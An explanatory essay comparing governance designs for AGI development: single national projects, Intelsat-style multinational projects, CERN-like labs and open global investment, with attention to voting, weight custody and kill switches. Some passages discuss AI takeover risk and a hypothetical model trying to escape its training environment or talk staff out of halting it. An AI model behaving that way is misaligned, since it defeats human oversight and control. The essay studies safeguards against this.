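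Critics of a single Western AI project are most confident that it would concentrate power. They argue that it would have no Western competitors with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would be closer to the White House, because a president has time to work closely with one project but not with ten.

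A government could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. It could also ban the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan that they think would still work once the project became very powerful, which is the main reason they judge centralisation "probably net bad". They also see little benefit to weigh against the danger, because they doubt that centralisation would make an AI takeover much less likely or an American victory much more likely.

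They call this judgement very uncertain. It could be wrong if only a single project could be secure enough, if regulators could not restrain several companies, if China lacks the chips to speed up, or if somebody designs checks that a powerful project could not ignore. They are more confident that the number of projects matters less than whether the chosen arrangement is done well or badly.

Some of their suggestions fall between a single project and several. One central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then pass models to several companies to finish and sell. Or several companies could train their own models but need a central body's approval for any that were much more capable than earlier models.

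Another suggestion is to require the leading developer to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If better algorithms and more hardware each triple effective compute every year, the total grows ninefold, so competitors would be about a year behind. This lag would shrink automatically during an intelligence explosion, to about five weeks if effective compute grew ten times as fast.

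### If losing control is the greater danger

People who worry more about losing control of AI than about humans abusing power may instead prefer fewer projects. Who controls an AI matters only if somebody can control it, and every independent project adds to the risk that somebody builds one that nobody can control. If each project has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five does is about 23%. They oppose having five competing superintelligence projects for the same reason that they oppose five more countries having nuclear weapons.

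The 23% figure depends on the projects making different mistakes. If they all use similar methods, they may all succeed or all fail, and having fewer of them would help less. A single project might also be more dangerous than each of the five if it moved faster or if incompetent people ran it.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) says competition is the natural choice if AGI is just another general-purpose technology. But he adds that if AGI could escape human control, the leading developer may need to pause at a critical point, which is easier with no competitor close behind.

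People can disagree about centralising AI development because they estimate the risks differently or because they weigh the outcomes differently. Suppose centralising reduces the chance of human extinction from loss of control by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of permanent dictatorship by 5. Somebody who considers the two outcomes equally bad should oppose it, while somebody who considers extinction at least three times as bad should support it. If centralising reduced the chance of extinction by 6 points instead, both should support it.

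Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%. This limits how much they think any policy could reduce that risk. For someone who puts it at 50%, much more depends on whether a single project would be careful or careless.

### Safeguards inside a single project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, proposes seven safeguards in case the American government centralises AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should. Most of the safeguards concern what happens when someone notices a danger.

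Even a junior engineer who sees a model trying to break out of its training environment should be able to halt the training run at once, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. A designated colleague who has no other contact with the model would carry out the halt, so that the model could not talk that person out of it. The teams that audit the project and estimate its risks might get a report within the hour. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and a board would have the final say.

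Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies use to alert the president and other leaders. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could raise less urgent concerns anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to resolve any dispute.

The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it the legal power to stop the project. Its approval, by more than a simple majority, would be necessary at four kinds of checkpoint:

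- before the main training run begins
- after that run, before further training
- before staff start to use the model inside the project
- before the model gains access to more systems, data or compute.

At each checkpoint the developers would have to present a safety case, an argument with evidence that the next step is safe. One team would audit the project's safety practices, and another would estimate the chance of catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the people who estimate risks to be separate from those who manage them, because managers may understate a risk they have decided to accept.

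Two of the safeguards concern other countries. The first is an office that would track foreign AI projects and prepare for crises such as a stolen model or a threat of war. It would be independent of the developers because they might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. The second is a separate project, perhaps at a national laboratory, that would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping to an agreement on AI.

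The last safeguard is a limit on how much AI may speed up research. If research became 30 times as fast, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. A hard limit would help them keep up, but it would also prevent the very large technical lead that many supporters of a single project want.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed these rules would probably have to pause. A government that had created the project to win a race would be tempted to change the rules instead. The proposal also doesn't address most of the danger of abuse by humans. It includes a plan for responding to a coup inside the project, but the board judges only whether a model is technically safe and has no say in how a president uses it.

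### What changes when governments share a project

In a multinational project, each government has a reason to stop the others from misusing the AI, because it could itself be the victim. Forethought argues in its note on world government that this safeguard matters most if the first AGI project could end up ruling the world. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network, as a promising model. The United States could have built the network alone but chose to share it, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War and partly because the system needed ground stations abroad. It founded Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and the network covered the world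 by 1969.

Intelsat allocated votes by each country's expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. But for fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed 12.5% from other members, so it could not act without some European support. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so with their support the United States could get past a European veto. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

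These terms were temporary, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%. Intelsat shows that a dominant country can agree to share control of an important technology and later give up its majority. But satellites gave the United States no way to overpower its partners. A country with superintelligence might have that power, and therefore much less reason to renegotiate.

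### Who could act alone

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train their own frontier models, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%.

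Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as which rules the AI follows and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The table assumes that the eight smaller founders have equal shares and that countries hold all the other shares, with full voting rights.

| Who votes in favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
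|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| The United States and all eight other founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except four of the smaller founders | 92.5% | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |

The United States could therefore run the project from day to day and veto anything, but it could not change the AI's rules unless at least five other founders agreed.

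This protection could fail because companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds. Only the requirement for the founders' consent would then prevent it from making major decisions alone. MacAskill's summary includes that requirement, but the draft treaty in his appendix does not.

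Forethought prefers fixed shares to votes based on population, because a country might use advanced technology to create huge numbers of new citizens, perhaps digital ones. Giving every country one vote would also be a problem, since people in around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power as an American.

### Why votes matter less than compute

A vote restrains a government only if it accepts the result or the other governments can enforce it. MacAskill would put half of the project's compute in the United States. Suppose the whole project has ten times as much compute as its nearest competitor. If the other founders voted against an American plan to use the AI and American troops then occupied the data centres in the United States, the American government would still have five times as much compute as the competitor. The partners could seize the other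 half, but it would be scattered across several countries.

The United States would also have much of the staff, since the project would hire companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic to develop the AI. The country already has most of the world's compute outside the project, so it could replace much of what it lost.

MacAskill suggests two defences. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This would protect a stored model well, but a running model is harder to protect because the chips need usable weights, and a government that controls the building might be able to copy them. The founders would also have kill switches that shut down the data centres. If any founder could use these alone, even a small one such as New Zealand could stop the project or threaten to.

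Bostrom describes a better arrangement, in which each country regularly sends a coded message and the data centres run only while enough messages arrive. If nine countries send messages and the data centres need four, any six countries could shut them down by withholding theirs, but five could not. The host country could not keep the data centres running by cutting the cables, as it could if they shut down only on command. Still, its engineers would have physical access to the chips and might find a way to remove the lock. The partners would gain time to respond, but how much is uncertain.

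Shared custody also means a model could be stolen from more places. One commenter on the EA Forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading from a multinational project, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. Splitting the weights would reduce the danger, but researchers from every member country would still learn how to build the next model.

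A multinational project might also struggle to stop a powerful member from leaving. MacAskill's draft treaty has no exit clause. A country that left and trained its own frontier models would lose its right to trade in AI products with the members, which might be enough to keep a small country in. The United States, however, could leave with half the compute and most of the developers. Its partners could try to deter it by threatening to withhold chip-making equipment, which the Netherlands and Japan could do more credibly than the others. But withholding equipment would take time to have an effect, and an American government that already had superintelligence might not need new machines.

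### Other ways to share a project

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each member state one vote and bases contributions mainly on national income. Members can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983. A similar laboratory for AGI might seem fairer to smaller countries. Bostrom thinks it would be slow to set up and would struggle to keep secrets with staff from all over the world. He also thinks states and companies would continue rival projects unless a separate agreement stopped them. CERN has also never had to resist a takeover by a host country, since a particle collider gives a government no power over its neighbours.

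The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is for "bridge powers", its term for countries that cannot reach the frontier alone. In October 2025 the United States had computing clusters equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. Europe plans five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The bridge powers also have ties to many leading researchers, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

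Abecassis and colleagues propose concentrating the work at a few main sites. Members could contribute money, chips, data or people, and might get access in proportion to their contribution. The partnership would aim to avoid depending on American or Chinese AI, and it would not need to lead the world to do that. Without the United States as a member, no single country would dominate the partnership to the same degree. However, it would rely on American-made chips, so Washington could still restrict its growth. The plan leaves the founders to decide how members vote, who holds the model weights and on what terms members can leave.

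Bostrom would rather use company law than create a new international organisation. In his open global investment model, people and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more AGI companies. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would then lose money if the host government seized a company, so they would have a reason to oppose a seizure. Companies could also put data centres abroad, and governments could promise by treaty not to nationalise them.

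Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a national project. On the Gini scale, where 0 is complete equality and 1 is complete inequality, he puts an American project at about 0.96, because it would exclude 95.8% of humanity. World share ownership is at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. But control could be much less equal than ownership. In his example, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. A founder who held 1% of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, would have 91% of the votes if everyone else held ordinary shares.

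Property rights would also protect the company better against seizure than against government pressure. The Pentagon took none of Anthropic's property when it excluded Anthropic from defence work, and foreign shareholders could have done little about the exclusion.

| Design | Who votes | Who holds the weights | Who can leave | Could a leading member seize it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Governments, with 52% for the United States | Each founder holds an encrypted part | The draft treaty does not say | Yes, unless the kill switches and encryption hold |
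| CERN-like laboratory | Governments, with one vote each | Probably the laboratory | Any member, if it copies CERN's rules | The host could, if it controls the site |
| Oxford blueprint | The founders would decide | The founders would decide | The founders would decide | Less easily, but a host could take its own site |
| Open global investment | Shareholders, some with many more votes than others | The company, perhaps in several countries | Anyone who can sell their shares | The host government could, at a high political and financial cost |

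The Oxford blueprint offers the best protection against a dominant member, mainly because it leaves out the United States, which has the most compute. For the same reason, it is the least likely of the four to produce a large technical lead. A coalition that includes the United States could gain such a lead, but its smaller members would have to secure their keys, data centres and chip supplies before the AI became so powerful that the United States no longer needed those members.
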